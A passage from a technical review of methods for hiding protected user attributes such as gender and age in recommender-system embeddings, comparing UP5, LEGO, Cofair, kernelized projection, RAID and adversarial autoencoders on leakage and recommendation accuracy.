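Σ α_i × v_i, with α = softmax(q·k₁, q·k₂, …),

where k_i and v_i are two learned transformations of the i-th token in the joined prompts, q is a learned query, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Training draws a random set of attributes at each step and updates only this module and the discriminators.

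A five-token prompt has about 92,000 parameters and the Prompt Mixture about 3 million, compared with 110 million in P5. Ten attributes would need roughly 4 million in total, for ten prompts and the Prompt Mixture. Training a separate five-token prompt for each of the 1,023 combinations of those attributes would take 94 million. UP5 also does not need Bea's gender as an input when it serves her, since her request is enough.

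The table shows UP5's results on MovieLens-1M when the prompt names the user and 101 candidate films but doesn't include the user's history. Hit@1 is the share of users whose hidden film ranks first. When a request covers several attributes, the AUC is the average across them.

| Attributes hidden | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 67.3% | 0.75 gender, 0.67 age, 0.57 occupation |
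| Gender | 16.4% | 65.8% | 0.54 |
| Age | 21.2% | 67.3% | 0.53 |
| Occupation | 21.0% | 69.5% | 0.50 |
| Gender and age | 16.3% | 66.9% | 0.54 |
| Gender and occupation | 18.7% | 66.4% | 0.52 |
| All three | 20.2% | 66.8% | 0.53 |

Hiding all three attributes lowered Hit@1 less than hiding gender alone did. Removing more information should not make films easier to rank, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the Prompt Mixture, which has far more trainable parameters than a single prompt and is also trained on the recommendation loss. Hua and colleagues do not test this explanation.

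A weakness of the design is that the discriminator receives only the vectors for the user's label. When the prompt includes a viewing history, P5 can also use the films' vectors, which may also reveal gender. Hua and colleagues partly checked for this by training a separate prompt to make the whole model output the user's gender. This prompt had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary P5 and 0.52 with the removal prompt in place. They later extended the work to recommenders built on LLaMA, a family of open-weight language models.

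In these experiments, the researchers either chose which attributes to hide or drew them at random. A real user's request may itself reveal something about the user. If women asked to hide their gender more often than men, for example, a request to hide gender would be evidence that the user is a woman.

### LEGO: one copy for each attribute

*LEGO* edits the user embeddings directly and uses no prompts. It makes one copy of the finished embedding table for each attribute and removes that attribute from the copy. A classifier q learns to predict the attribute, and LEGO uses it to estimate the mutual information between the embeddings and the attribute:

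average over users i of [ log q(aᵢ | uᵢ) − average over users j of log q(aⱼ | uᵢ) ],

where uᵢ is user i's vector and aᵢ is that user's true attribute value. The estimate is high when the classifier finds users' own values more likely than the values of other users.

In the six-user example, suppose the classifier gives Ana a 0.82 probability of being a woman, which has a logarithm of −0.2. Averaging the log probabilities for Ana's vector over all six users' genders, two women and four men, gives −1.2, so Ana contributes −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0 to the estimate. Carl has the same vector but is a man, so his probability is 0.18, its logarithm is −1.7, and he contributes −1.7 + 1.2 = −0.5.

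LEGO then adjusts the vectors to lower the estimate, which moves Ana's vector towards the men's side and Carl's further towards the women's. So, as with gradient reversal, two users with identical histories can end up with different vectors. LEGO limits the damage by keeping the whole table within a fixed distance ε of the original. If a step goes beyond that distance, LEGO moves the table back to the boundary.

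To hide several attributes, LEGO combines the copies:

combined embedding = α₁ × (copy without gender) + α₂ × (copy without age) + …,

with positive weights that add up to 1. It learns only these weights, again by minimising estimated mutual information, and uses the same weights for every user. When a new requirement adds an attribute, the platform makes one more copy and fits new weights. Ten attributes need ten copies, plus a short list of weights for each combination of two or more. LEGO learns no general rule for removing an attribute, however, so a user who joins later needs a newly treated vector.

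The copy with age removed still contains gender, so combining the copies brings back some gender information. On MovieLens-1M with LightGCN, an attacker's balanced accuracy on gender fell from 0.713 to 0.512 when LEGO removed gender alone, but only to 0.551 when it also removed occupation. The next table gives averages over the hidden attributes. Chance accuracy differs between rows because age has three bands here and occupation has 21 categories.

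| Attributes hidden | Attacker's balanced accuracy, before and after | Chance | NDCG@10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.713 → 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.046 → 0.045 |
| Gender and age | 0.675 → 0.508 | 0.417 | 0.046 → 0.044 |
| Gender, age and occupation | 0.483 → 0.390 | 0.294 | 0.046 → 0.045 |

LEGO hardly changed NDCG@10, which is low because the test ranks the entire catalogue. But with all three attributes hidden, the attacker kept about half of its advantage over chance. Fitting the weights helps. In a similar test with another recommender, it lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.456 with equal weights to 0.416.

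LEGO's main competitor in these experiments was AdvX, which extends Ganhör and colleagues' Adv-MultVAE with a discriminator for each attribute. Averaged over all the tests, AdvX lowered NDCG@10 by 30% and LEGO by 3.4%. But AdvX sometimes removed more attribute information. AdvX brought balanced accuracy down to 0.263, below chance, when all three attributes were hidden on the variational autoencoder, while LEGO left it at 0.396. AdvX also roughly halved NDCG@10 in that test, so part of LEGO's advantage in recommendation accuracy comes from removing less.

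The paper also offers a theorem that limits how much worse the two-step method can be than a version that treats all the copies and weights together. This limit grows with the size of the embeddings. The paper presents the theorem as a guarantee that LEGO protects all the attributes at once, but the theorem does not show that either version leaves little information behind. On MovieLens-1M with LightGCN, the estimated mutual information, summed over the attributes, was similar for LEGO (0.79) and the joint version (0.75), and neither value was near zero.

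### One attribute at five strengths

A platform may also want to change how thoroughly it hides an attribute. In *Post-Training Fairness Control*, Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) trained a single model, Cofair, that offers five removal strengths instead of only on or off. They tested it only on gender and did not combine it with a choice of which attributes to remove.

Cofair takes a user embedding e from an existing recommender and produces a version for each of five levels of attribute removal. One small network computes a part that all the levels share, S(e), and a separate adapter for each level t computes a correction, P_t(e). An output layer combines the two into the embedding for that level. Cofair trains all the levels together against a discriminator. The platform can change the level later just by switching adapters.

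Training should make each user's gender harder to predict at every higher level. Cofair therefore adds a penalty for each user and each pair of neighbouring levels,

ln(1 + eˣ), where x = (discriminator's loss at level t) − (its loss at level t + 1).

If the discriminator's loss for Bea falls from 0.7 to 0.5 at the next level, her gender has become easier to predict, and the penalty is 0.80. If the loss rises to 0.9, the penalty is 0.60. Chen and colleagues say the penalty guarantees progress for every user, but it only encourages progress, since training can still make Bea's gender easier to predict if that improves recommendations enough to offset the higher penalty.

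From the weakest level to the strongest, the difference between the items in men's and women's top-ten lists fell by 30%, from 0.271 to 0.189, and NDCG@10 fell by 5%, from 0.202 to 0.191. Without the penalty for individual users, the first four levels were almost the same, with list differences between 0.260 and 0.273. The penalty mainly spread the levels out, so the platform had distinct options to choose from.

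Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminator's best score sets an upper limit on the violation of demographic parity. As stated, this limit is never below 1, the largest violation possible, so it rules nothing out. Their proof does support a useful version that subtracts 1 from the limit.

Training once usually saves time. Multiplying the reported seconds per epoch by the number of epochs gives about 36 seconds for Cofair with matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, against 135 to 1,105 seconds for four methods that need a new run for each level. With LightGCN on Last.fm, however, AFRL needed about 620 seconds and Cofair about 990. The number of combinations would also become large again if users could set a level for each attribute. Three attributes, each off or at one of five levels, allow 6³ − 1 = 215 possible requests.

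### Projection in two dimensions

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, remove attributes from a language-model recommender by linear algebra. They build on iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute and then deletes the direction the probe uses. For a vector h and a probe with weights w, the result is

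h − (h·w)/(w·w) × w.

The rule from the six-user example, which subtracts the second number from the first, is a probe with weights w = (1, −1). For Ana's vector h, h·w is 1.5 and w·w is 2, so the projection subtracts 0.75 × (1, −1) from h.

| User | Gender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | (1, −0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Bea | woman | (0.5, −1) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Carl | man | (1, −0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
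| Dan | man | (−0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Eli | man | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Finn | man | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Every user's first and second numbers are now equal. An attacker who guesses "woman" for higher remaining numbers gets an AUC of 0.56, down from 0.875. The projection has also erased the difference between liking romances and liking war films, so the romance and the war film now both score 0.25 for Ana and for Dan. The only preference left is how much each of them likes comedies relative to the other two films.

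Real vectors have many more dimensions, so deleting one loses less information. The method then trains another probe on the projected vectors, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until leakage falls below a chosen threshold.

### Random Fourier features

A linear probe cannot find every pattern. Suppose a vector has only one number, h, which is 1 or −1 for women and 0 for men. No single cut-off separates the two groups. But cos(π × h) is −1 for women and 1 for men, so a linear probe given this cosine separates them perfectly.

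Cui and colleagues do not know in advance which cosines will help, so they add 4,096 random ones, called random Fourier features. Each has the form

√(2/4096) × cos(ω·h + b),

with ω drawn from a normal distribution and b drawn evenly between 0 and 2π. The dot product of two users' features approximates a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. Linear probes on these features can therefore detect curved patterns in the original vectors. Cui and colleagues also add a little random noise before computing the features, so that probes do not overlook directions in which the vectors barely vary.

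They then project the long vector of the original numbers and the 4,096 cosines. The language model can accept only the original number of dimensions, so they keep just the block of the projection matrix that acts on the original vector. The one-number example shows that this can affect removal, although they say it does not. The probe in that example relies entirely on the cosine, so the full projection deletes the cosine and leaves h unchanged. The block they keep therefore multiplies h by 1 and removes nothing. If a probe gives equal weight to h and the cosine, the block multiplies h by 0.5, and an attacker can recover h by doubling the result. The block deletes a direction completely only when the probes can express that direction without the cosines.

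### Repairing the damage

Applying the full projections for gender, age and occupation one after another could delete too much. For several attributes, Cui and colleagues therefore use a gate that reads a summary of the prompt and gives each attribute k a weight α_k. The weights add up to 1, and the vector becomes

h* = h + Σ α_k × (P_k h − h),

where P_k is the projection for attribute k. With a single attribute, the weight would have to be 1 and the projection would apply in full. With three equally weighted attributes, each projection applies at one-third strength. If the other two leave Ana's vector unchanged, it moves only from (1, −0.5) to (0.75, −0.25). The difference between her two numbers falls from 1.5 to 1, not to 0, and the old rule still labels her a woman.

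The repair step then adds one low-rank adapter, called an expert, for each attribute. If O is the layer's original output matrix, the new output is

O h* + Σ β_k × U_k V_k h*.

V_k compresses the vector to eight numbers, U_k expands it again, and β_k is a second gate between 0 and 1. They are meant to restore useful information without restoring the attribute. But the gates and experts are trained only to predict the right film, so nothing in their training directly penalizes revealing gender. As a safeguard, a new probe checks for leakage after each training epoch, and the projections are recomputed if it finds too much.

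### Reading the March 2026 results

The recommender combines Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from 2024, with LLaRA, a method that feeds it embeddings from a conventional recommender. The language model's weights stay frozen, and only the added adapters are trained. Cui and colleagues compare their results with the published scores for UP5, which builds on the older and smaller P5. The table compares each method's Hit@1 with that of its own untreated model. The untreated P5 scores come from Hua and colleagues.

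| Test and attributes hidden | P5 → UP5 | LLaRA → after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens with history, gender | 30.3% → 26.8% | 58.0% → 39.7% |
| MovieLens with history, age | 30.3% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 38.2% |
| MovieLens with history, occupation | 30.3% → 31.7% | 58.0% → 38.6% |
| MovieLens with history, all three | not reported | 58.0% → 56.1% |
| MovieLens without history, gender | 20.6% → 16.4% | 45.2% → 36.9% |
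| MovieLens without history, all three | 20.6% → 20.2% | 45.2% → 43.2% |
| Insurance, marital status | 82.5% → 81.0% | 57.7% → 54.2% |
| Insurance, age | 82.5% → 82.5% | 57.7% → 55.6% |
| Insurance, occupation | 82.5% → 82.5% | 57.7% → 56.1% |
| Insurance, all three | 82.5% → 81.6% | 57.7% → 57.4% |

Cui and colleagues report that, with one attribute hidden on MovieLens, their recommender's Hit@1 was 8 to 13 points higher than UP5's. That lead comes from starting with a stronger model. With viewing histories, hiding gender lowered their recommender's score by 18 points and P5's by less than four.

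Surprisingly, hiding all three attributes lowered accuracy by only two points. Unlike the single-attribute version, the multi-attribute version uses a gate to weaken each projection and experts to repair the output. Either could explain the higher accuracy, but Cui and colleagues did not test them separately. Weaker projections should also leave more leakage, yet the attacker's AUC was on average only 0.0017 from 0.5 with all three attributes hidden, compared with 0.009 with gender alone. The repair step does not obviously explain this, since it is not trained to hide anything. It would be useful to test the single-attribute version with the repair step and the multi-attribute version without it.

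The gain also depends on the measure. Without viewing histories, hiding all three attributes gave a higher Hit@1 than hiding gender alone but a lower Hit@10 (66.1% compared with 73.0%).

According to the text, UP5 leads on Hit@1 on the insurance data only for marital status, but the results show it ahead in all four rows, by 24 to 27 points. Untreated P5 was already 25 points ahead of untreated LLaRA, so this lead is weak evidence about either removal method. For age and occupation, the UP5 scores that Hua and colleagues report match those of untreated P5 in every hit rate and in the attacker's AUC. Those two rows therefore seem to compare Cui and colleagues' treated recommender with one that had nothing removed.

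## Does removal cost accuracy?

A recommender may lose accuracy because its predictions needed the protected attribute, or because the training that hides the attribute also damages other information about users. Better training could prevent that damage, but no method can replace information the predictions need. A large loss in one experiment therefore doesn't prove that removing the attribute always reduces accuracy that much.

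### The information ceiling

Resheff and colleagues state their theorem as a condition under which a recommender must leak, but it also sets a ceiling on accuracy. Let v be whether a user likes a film, v̂ the prediction and d the protected attribute. If v̂ is independent of d, then

I(v; v̂) ≤ H(v | d),

where I is mutual information and H(v | d) is the uncertainty about v that remains once d is known. The reasoning is short. When v̂ is independent of d, knowing d cannot make v̂ less informative about v. And once d is known, v̂ cannot supply more information than the uncertainty that is left.

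Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men like a film. Half of all users like it, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once gender is known, it is

−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits.

A prediction independent of gender can therefore carry at most 0.971 bits out of 1. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men like the film, the maximum falls to 0.469 bits.

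The real limit is lower in both cases. If 60% of women and 40% of men like a film, the best possible prediction splits each gender into 40% who certainly like it, 40% who certainly do not, and a middle 20% in which all the women like it and all the men do not. The prediction gives no information about whether a user in the middle group likes the film, so it carries 0.8 bits. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the middle group is 80% of users and the limit is 0.2 bits.

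A recommender can be useful while staying below the ceiling and leaking nothing, so Resheff and colleagues' corollary that every meaningful recommender must leak does not follow. Suppose half of the women and half of the men enjoy slow films. Among women, a particular film appeals to 80% of those who enjoy slow films and 40% of those who don't. Among men, the figures are 60% and 20%. A recommender that uses only the taste for slow films is right 70% of the time. Its predictions carry 0.119 bits of information about who likes the film and none about gender.

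However, removal can reduce accuracy even when a recommender is far below the 0.971-bit ceiling. If the same recommender could also use gender, its predictions would carry 0.154 bits. Hiding gender lowers that by 0.035 bits, almost a quarter.

### A bound on errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit on yes-or-no predictions. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the right answer is yes. If the predictions satisfy demographic parity, then

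(error rate for women) + (error rate for men) ≥ |base rate for women − base rate for men|.

In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share who like the film (the base rate) and the share the system predicts will like it. Demographic parity makes the predicted share equal for both groups. If the base rates are 60% and 40% and the predicted share is 50%, each group has an error rate of at least 10%. Moving the predicted share closer to one group's base rate lowers that group's minimum error rate but raises the other's. With base rates of 90% and 10%, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one group has an error rate of 40% or more. If parity is only approximate, the minimum for the sum of the error rates falls by the remaining difference between the predicted shares.

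The bound holds for every algorithm, but it is weak for most films because the average MovieLens-1M user has rated under 5% of the catalogue. If 6% of women and 4% of men have watched a film, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 2%. A system that predicts nobody will watch the film satisfies demographic parity, and its error rates add up to 10%, so the bound hardly restricts a realistic recommender. The bound matters more where the groups' choices differ sharply. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a similar bound for predictions of real numbers, such as star ratings.

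Zhao and Gordon also ran an experiment in which most of the accuracy loss came from setting the removal strength too high. They trained a network on US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, and used a discriminator to remove gender. Without removal, the network was wrong for 15.7% of people, and the shares of men and women it predicted to earn that much differed by 18.9 percentage points. At a removal strength of 5, the error rate rose to 16.6% and the difference fell to 3.2 points. Raising the strength to 50 increased the error rate to 20.1% but only reduced the difference to 2.8 points.

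### Adv-MultVAE and the extra training

Ganhör and colleagues tried to separate the effect of removal from the effect of longer training. They divided the users of MovieLens-1M into five groups and used three for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing, rotating the roles. For each test user, the model received 80% of their history and had to recommend the rest. They repeated this on a music dataset with 19,972 listeners and 99,639 tracks.

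Ganhör and colleagues trained the models for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on the film data and 100 on the music data. For the ordinary variational autoencoder, they kept the version from the epoch with the best recommendations. For Adv-MultVAE, they kept the version whose discriminator did worst, which usually came at the end of training. They also tested the ordinary model from its last epoch.

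| Data | Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Ordinary, best epoch | 0.707 | 0.621 | 0.596 |
| Films | Ordinary, last epoch | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.566 |
| Films | Adv-MultVAE | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| Music | Ordinary, best epoch | 0.717 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Music | Ordinary, last epoch | 0.717 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Music | Adv-MultVAE | 0.609 | 0.206 | 0.189 |

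Adv-MultVAE lost 4.5% of NDCG@10 on films and 2.4% on music compared with the best ordinary model, and both losses were statistically significant. It lost no accuracy compared with the ordinary model from the last epoch. Both models recommended best early in training, then began to fit the training users too closely and do worse on new ones. Leakage fell only later. Ganhör and colleagues conclude that the choice of epoch caused most of the loss.

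A company deciding whether to adopt Adv-MultVAE should still count the full 4.5%, because without removal it would have stopped training at the best epoch. But the comparison at equal training time is more useful for judging whether film recommendations need information about gender, and it suggests that they need little. Stronger regularisation might also reduce the overfitting, as might choosing the epoch based on both accuracy and leakage.

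Equal training time is an imperfect control because the reversed gradient restricts what the encoder can store, which may itself reduce overfitting. That gain could mask a small loss from the missing gender information. Adv-MultVAE also left the attacker at 0.572 on films and 0.609 on music, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy would be lost if the remaining gender information were removed.

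A follow-up from the same research group, *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller loss. Removing gender lowered NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M from 0.627 to 0.612, or 2.5%, and the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.59. On a smaller selection of music data, NDCG@10 fell by 2.0% and balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.53. The researchers trained every model for 200 epochs but do not say which epoch they tested, so these losses may again include some effect of overfitting.

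Removing age reduced accuracy less. It lowered NDCG@10 on films by 0.3%, while the attacker's average error in guessing a user's age rose from 14.5% to 17.1% of the age scale. At the settings that hid gender best, removing both attributes gave almost the same NDCG@10 on films as removing gender alone, but lowered it by a further 1.4% on music.

### A loss of ten users

Resheff and colleagues describe the accuracy loss from removal as marginal. They hid the last film each MovieLens-1M user watched and counted how often it appeared in the top ten recommendations. With ten-dimensional user embeddings and λ = 0.1, the share fell from 3.05% to 2.88%, or from about 184 to 174 of the 6,040 users.

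A difference of ten users is too small to distinguish a loss from chance. If the two models succeeded for unrelated sets of users, the difference between their counts would typically vary by about 19 users by chance. The models probably succeeded for many of the same users, which reduces the variation. Even so, a difference of ten would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 27 users for whom exactly one model succeeded.

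The same experiment gives better evidence that removal did cost accuracy. Resheff and colleagues tried three vector lengths with four removal strengths each:

| Vector length | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers | 3.05% | 2.76% | 2.88% | 2.43% | 2.67% |
| 20 numbers | 3.00% | 2.68% | 2.04% | 2.20% | 2.07% |
| 50 numbers | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.22% | 2.22% | 2.15% |

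All twelve treated models did worse than the untreated model with vectors of the same length. The loss the paper emphasises, 5.6%, is the smallest of the twelve, and the average is about 17%. With vectors of twenty numbers and λ = 0.1, the attacker again did no better than always guessing the largest group, but the recommender succeeded for 58 fewer users, a 32% loss that is too large to attribute to chance. Vectors of ten numbers were the better choice here, but a platform that already uses longer ones should not expect to lose only 5.6%.

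### Removal without a discriminator

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAID* that discriminators reduce accuracy more than necessary because their training is unstable. Their method, RAID, starts with ordinary training, then computes a common distribution of user vectors that lies as close as possible to both the men's and the women's vectors, with a penalty for damaging recommendations. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. RAID then moves both groups towards the common distribution while continuing to learn from users' choices. If the two groups end up with identical distributions, no attacker can tell them apart.

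Feng and colleagues compared RAID with a discriminator on three recommenders. They hid one item per user and ranked the whole catalogue. The table shows the results for gender on MovieLens-1M and on Last.fm-360K, which has about 130,000 listeners. BAcc is the attacker's balanced accuracy.

| Data and recommender | BAcc, untreated | Discriminator: BAcc | Discriminator: NDCG@10 lost | RAID: BAcc | RAID: NDCG@10 lost |
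|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, deep matrix factorisation | 0.75 | 0.61 | 6% | 0.50 | 12% |
| MovieLens, neural collaborative filtering | 0.75 | 0.52 | 13% | 0.50 | 13% |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.70 | 0.60 | 14% | 0.50 | 12% |
| Last.fm, deep matrix factorisation | 0.71 | 0.51 | 4% | 0.49 | 0% |
| Last.fm, neural collaborative filtering | 0.72 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.50 | 2% |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 0.73 | 0.78 | 18% | 0.64 | 0% |

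The accuracy lost to RAID varied greatly between datasets. On Last.fm, it hid gender completely in two recommenders and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. On MovieLens-1M, it reduced accuracy by 12% to 13%, although the untreated embeddings leaked about as much. How easily an attacker can find gender in an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will drop when gender is removed.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues found that equally thorough removal can reduce recommendation accuracy by very different amounts. With neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens-1M, the untreated NDCG@10 was 0.054. RAID lowered it to 0.047 and reduced the attacker's balanced accuracy to 0.50, which is chance level. When they switched off the part of the training that learns from users' choices, balanced accuracy was again 0.50, but NDCG@10 fell to 0.029. Most of this larger drop came from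 the training procedure, since removal was equally thorough in both cases.

On average, RAID lowered NDCG by 6% and the discriminator lowered it by 15% across four datasets with two attributes each. The discriminator also increased leakage in three of the six Last.fm tests, as it did in Resheff and colleagues' experiment with fifty-number embeddings. Training seems not to have converged in these runs, and a specialist in discriminators might have tuned it better.

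### Losses across the studies

The next table lists accuracy losses from experiments, nearly all of which also report an attacker's score. The data are MovieLens-1M and the attribute is gender unless noted. The table omits FairDDA and Cofair because their results measure how much men's and women's recommendations differ, which is not comparable with an attacker's score.

| Study or method | Measure of accuracy | Loss | Attacker, before → after |
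|---|---|---|---|
| Resheff and colleagues (gender and age) | Hit@10 | 5.6% | 77.0% → 71.3% correct on gender; 71.7% for always guessing "male" |
| Bose and Hamilton (three attributes) | error in star ratings | 17% | AUC 0.71 → 0.51 on gender |
| Ganhör and colleagues | NDCG@10 | 4.5% | BAcc 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Ganhör and colleagues, music | NDCG@10 | 2.4% | BAcc 0.72 → 0.61 |
| Escobedo and colleagues | NDCG@10 | 2.5% | BAcc 0.70 → 0.59 |
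| Escobedo and colleagues, music | NDCG@10 | 2.0% | BAcc 0.67 → 0.53 |
| FairRec, news | NDCG@10 | 2.5% | 70% → 53% correct from the top ten stories; chance is 50% |
| Discriminator in the COFFEE experiments, game reviews | BERTScore | 9.2% | not reported |
| AFRL | NDCG@10, 100 candidates | 2.4% | AUC 0.76 → 0.55 |
| Filters, in AFRL's tests | NDCG@10, 100 candidates | 16% | AUC 0.76 → 0.64 |
| PFRec, in AFRL's tests | NDCG@10, 100 candidates | 16% | AUC 0.76 → 0.52 |
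| FFVAE, in AFRL's tests | NDCG@10, 100 candidates | 27% | AUC 0.76 → 0.57 |
| UP5, no viewing history | Hit@1, 101 candidates | 20% | AUC 0.75 → 0.54 |
| Discriminator, in RAID's tests | NDCG@10 | 6–14% | BAcc 0.70–0.75 → 0.52–0.61 |
| RAID | NDCG@10 | 12–13% | BAcc 0.70–0.75 → 0.50 |
| Xin and colleagues, inferred labels | Recall@20 | 1.3% | AUC 0.72 → 0.60 |
| LEGO with LightGCN | NDCG@10 | 2% | BAcc 0.71 → 0.51 |
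| FedAU2 with FedNCF | NDCG@10 | 10% | BAcc 0.70 → 0.51 |
| FedAU2 with FedVAE | NDCG@10 | 4.3% | BAcc 0.72 → 0.55 |
| Cui and colleagues, no viewing history | Hit@1 | 18% | AUC about 0.01 from chance after removal |

The loss column is a poor way to rank the methods, partly because researchers often test their own method against rivals that they tuned themselves. In Li, Chen and colleagues' own experiments, their filters lost 3.6% of NDCG@5 with matrix factorisation. In *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, the same filters lost 10% of NDCG@10 with matrix factorisation. In PFRec's tests, they lost 30% with SASRec on one of the shopping datasets. Differences in recommenders and data explain some of this variation, but each paper with a competing method reported a larger loss than the filters' inventors did.

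A comparison can also use a competing method in a way its inventors did not intend. *LEGO* tests single-attribute methods by applying them repeatedly, removing gender, then age from the result, then occupation from that, so damage from each round can accumulate.

Mistakes in published results add to the uncertainty. The AFRL paper reports an NDCG@10 of 0.3122 for AFRL with matrix factorisation and gender hidden, which would be a loss of 25%. FFVAE has the same score in the row above, although its Hit@10 is much lower (0.56 compared with AFRL's 0.67). AFRL loses 5% to 7.5% for the other six combinations of attributes, so somebody probably copied the wrong number.

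Differences in leakage are a bigger obstacle to comparing methods. In RAID's test with LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, RAID leaked less than the discriminator and also lost less accuracy. With deep matrix factorisation, it leaked less but lost twice as much accuracy. Judging which did better there requires knowing how much accuracy the discriminator would lose if its leakage were cut to a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Running each method at many removal strengths solves this problem, because accuracy can then be compared at equal leakage. The AFRL paper plots accuracy against leakage in this way for its own method and its rivals.

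Feng and colleagues also made one comparison at similar leakage, on MovieLens-100K, a small dataset with 943 users. RAID had an NDCG@10 of 0.085 and the discriminator 0.074, but their Hit@10 scores were 15.5% and 15.1%, a difference of only about four users.

The choice of test candidates can also change the result. Suppose removal pushes a user's hidden film from 5th to 20th place among 3,706 films. A test that ranks the whole catalogue counts this as a miss because the film drops out of the top ten. In a test against 99 random films, the expected number of films ranked above it rises only from 0.1 to 0.5, so the test records almost no loss. If removal instead pushes the film from 100th to 200th place, the full test records no change because the film was already outside the top ten. The sampled test records a loss because the expected number of films above it doubles from 2.6 to 5.3. Feng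 and colleagues ranked the whole catalogue because earlier research had found sampled scores unstable and inconsistent with scores from the full catalogue.

Even within one experiment, the size of the loss depends on the metric. Hiding gender in UP5 lowered Hit@1 by 20% but Hit@10 by only 2%, so when the held-out film lost first place, it usually stayed in the top ten. That loss matters more to a service that plays one film automatically than to one that shows ten. Star-rating error and similarity to a written review measure performance on other tasks, and a 10% change in one metric has no fixed equivalent in another.

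On MovieLens-1M, researchers who tested their own methods and left the attacker at 0.55 or higher lost less than 5% of recommendation accuracy. Most methods that brought the attacker within 0.02 of chance lost between 10% and 18%. Removing the last traces of gender may therefore reduce accuracy the most. LEGO is the main exception, losing about 2% while holding the attacker to a balanced accuracy of 0.51. If other researchers can reproduce that result, near-complete removal need not cause a large loss.

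### Independent replications

Few of these figures have independent support. The paper by Escobedo and colleagues shares authors with the original Adv-MultVAE paper, and researchers promoting another method ran the tests in the LEGO and RAID papers.

In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected 15 methods for treating users more fairly and got 8 to work. They had no method of their own to promote, and they ran all eight on the same data with the same training and test split. Accuracy usually changed little. Only one of the eight, FairGo, filters embeddings with a discriminator, and its published code lacked important parts until its authors supplied a new version.

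On MovieLens-1M, FairGo slightly improved the root mean squared error in predicted ratings from 0.895 to 0.892 when it removed gender, but worsened it to 0.908 when it removed age. This is weaker evidence that removal preserves accuracy than it seems, because the untreated recommender had little accuracy to lose. A simple rule that predicts average ratings without personalisation scored 0.905. Boratto and colleagues measured how much the distributions of predicted ratings differed between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not test whether gender or age could be recovered from the embeddings. The difference fell only from 0.048 to 0.045 for gender and rose slightly for age, so FairGo may have had little effect on accuracy because it changed little.

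On a music dataset with 268 users, FairGo lowered the error by 20%, from 1.609 to 1.283. But the average-rating rule had an even lower error, 1.239. The untreated recommender had evidently failed to learn the data, so FairGo's improvement over it does not show that removal helps accuracy.

Better evidence comes from another method in the replication, by Kamishima and colleagues, which penalises a recommender when its predicted ratings depend on the protected attribute but doesn't try to remove the attribute from the embeddings. In Boratto and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, the strongest versions reduced the difference between age groups from 0.084 to 0.018 and raised the error by only 1%. For gender, the difference fell from 0.056 to 0.032 and the error rose by 0.8%. Predicted ratings can therefore become much less dependent on age with little loss of accuracy, at least when accuracy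 is measured by the average error in star ratings.

### Recorded choices and real users

All the losses in the table come from tests on recorded behaviour. Wang and colleagues' survey of paid raters is the closest of these experiments to a user study, but the raters did not use a recommender or judge any text from the version that removed gender with a discriminator.

Testing on recorded behaviour can make removal look more harmful to accuracy than it is. Suppose a film site has mostly shown romances to women. Many men who would have enjoyed a romance never saw one recommended, so their histories contain few. If a recommender with gender removed from its user embeddings suggests a romance to one of these men, the test counts it as an error unless he happened to watch that film. The original recommender scores better because it repeats the old pattern. The less stereotyped recommendations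 that Resheff and colleagues hoped for therefore add almost nothing to the measured accuracy.

An average can also understate the harm, because a 2% loss in NDCG@10 may look negligible while a small group of users gets much worse recommendations. A platform could check for both errors by randomly assigning users to a recommender with or without the protected attributes removed and comparing what they choose, how they rate it and whether they keep using the service.

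## Can the attribute still be recovered?

During training, the recommender only has to mislead one classifier, the discriminator, in its current state. The rule in the six-user example predicts "woman" when a vector's first number exceeds its second. If training moved every woman's vector to the "man" side of that line and every man's to the "woman" side, the rule would misclassify everyone, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors would learn the reversed rule and recover the attribute perfectly. Some of the attribute may also remain recoverable when the discriminator scores 50%, because the discriminator may not have adjusted to the latest changes in the vectors or may be too small to represent the remaining pattern.

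### A discriminator at 49%

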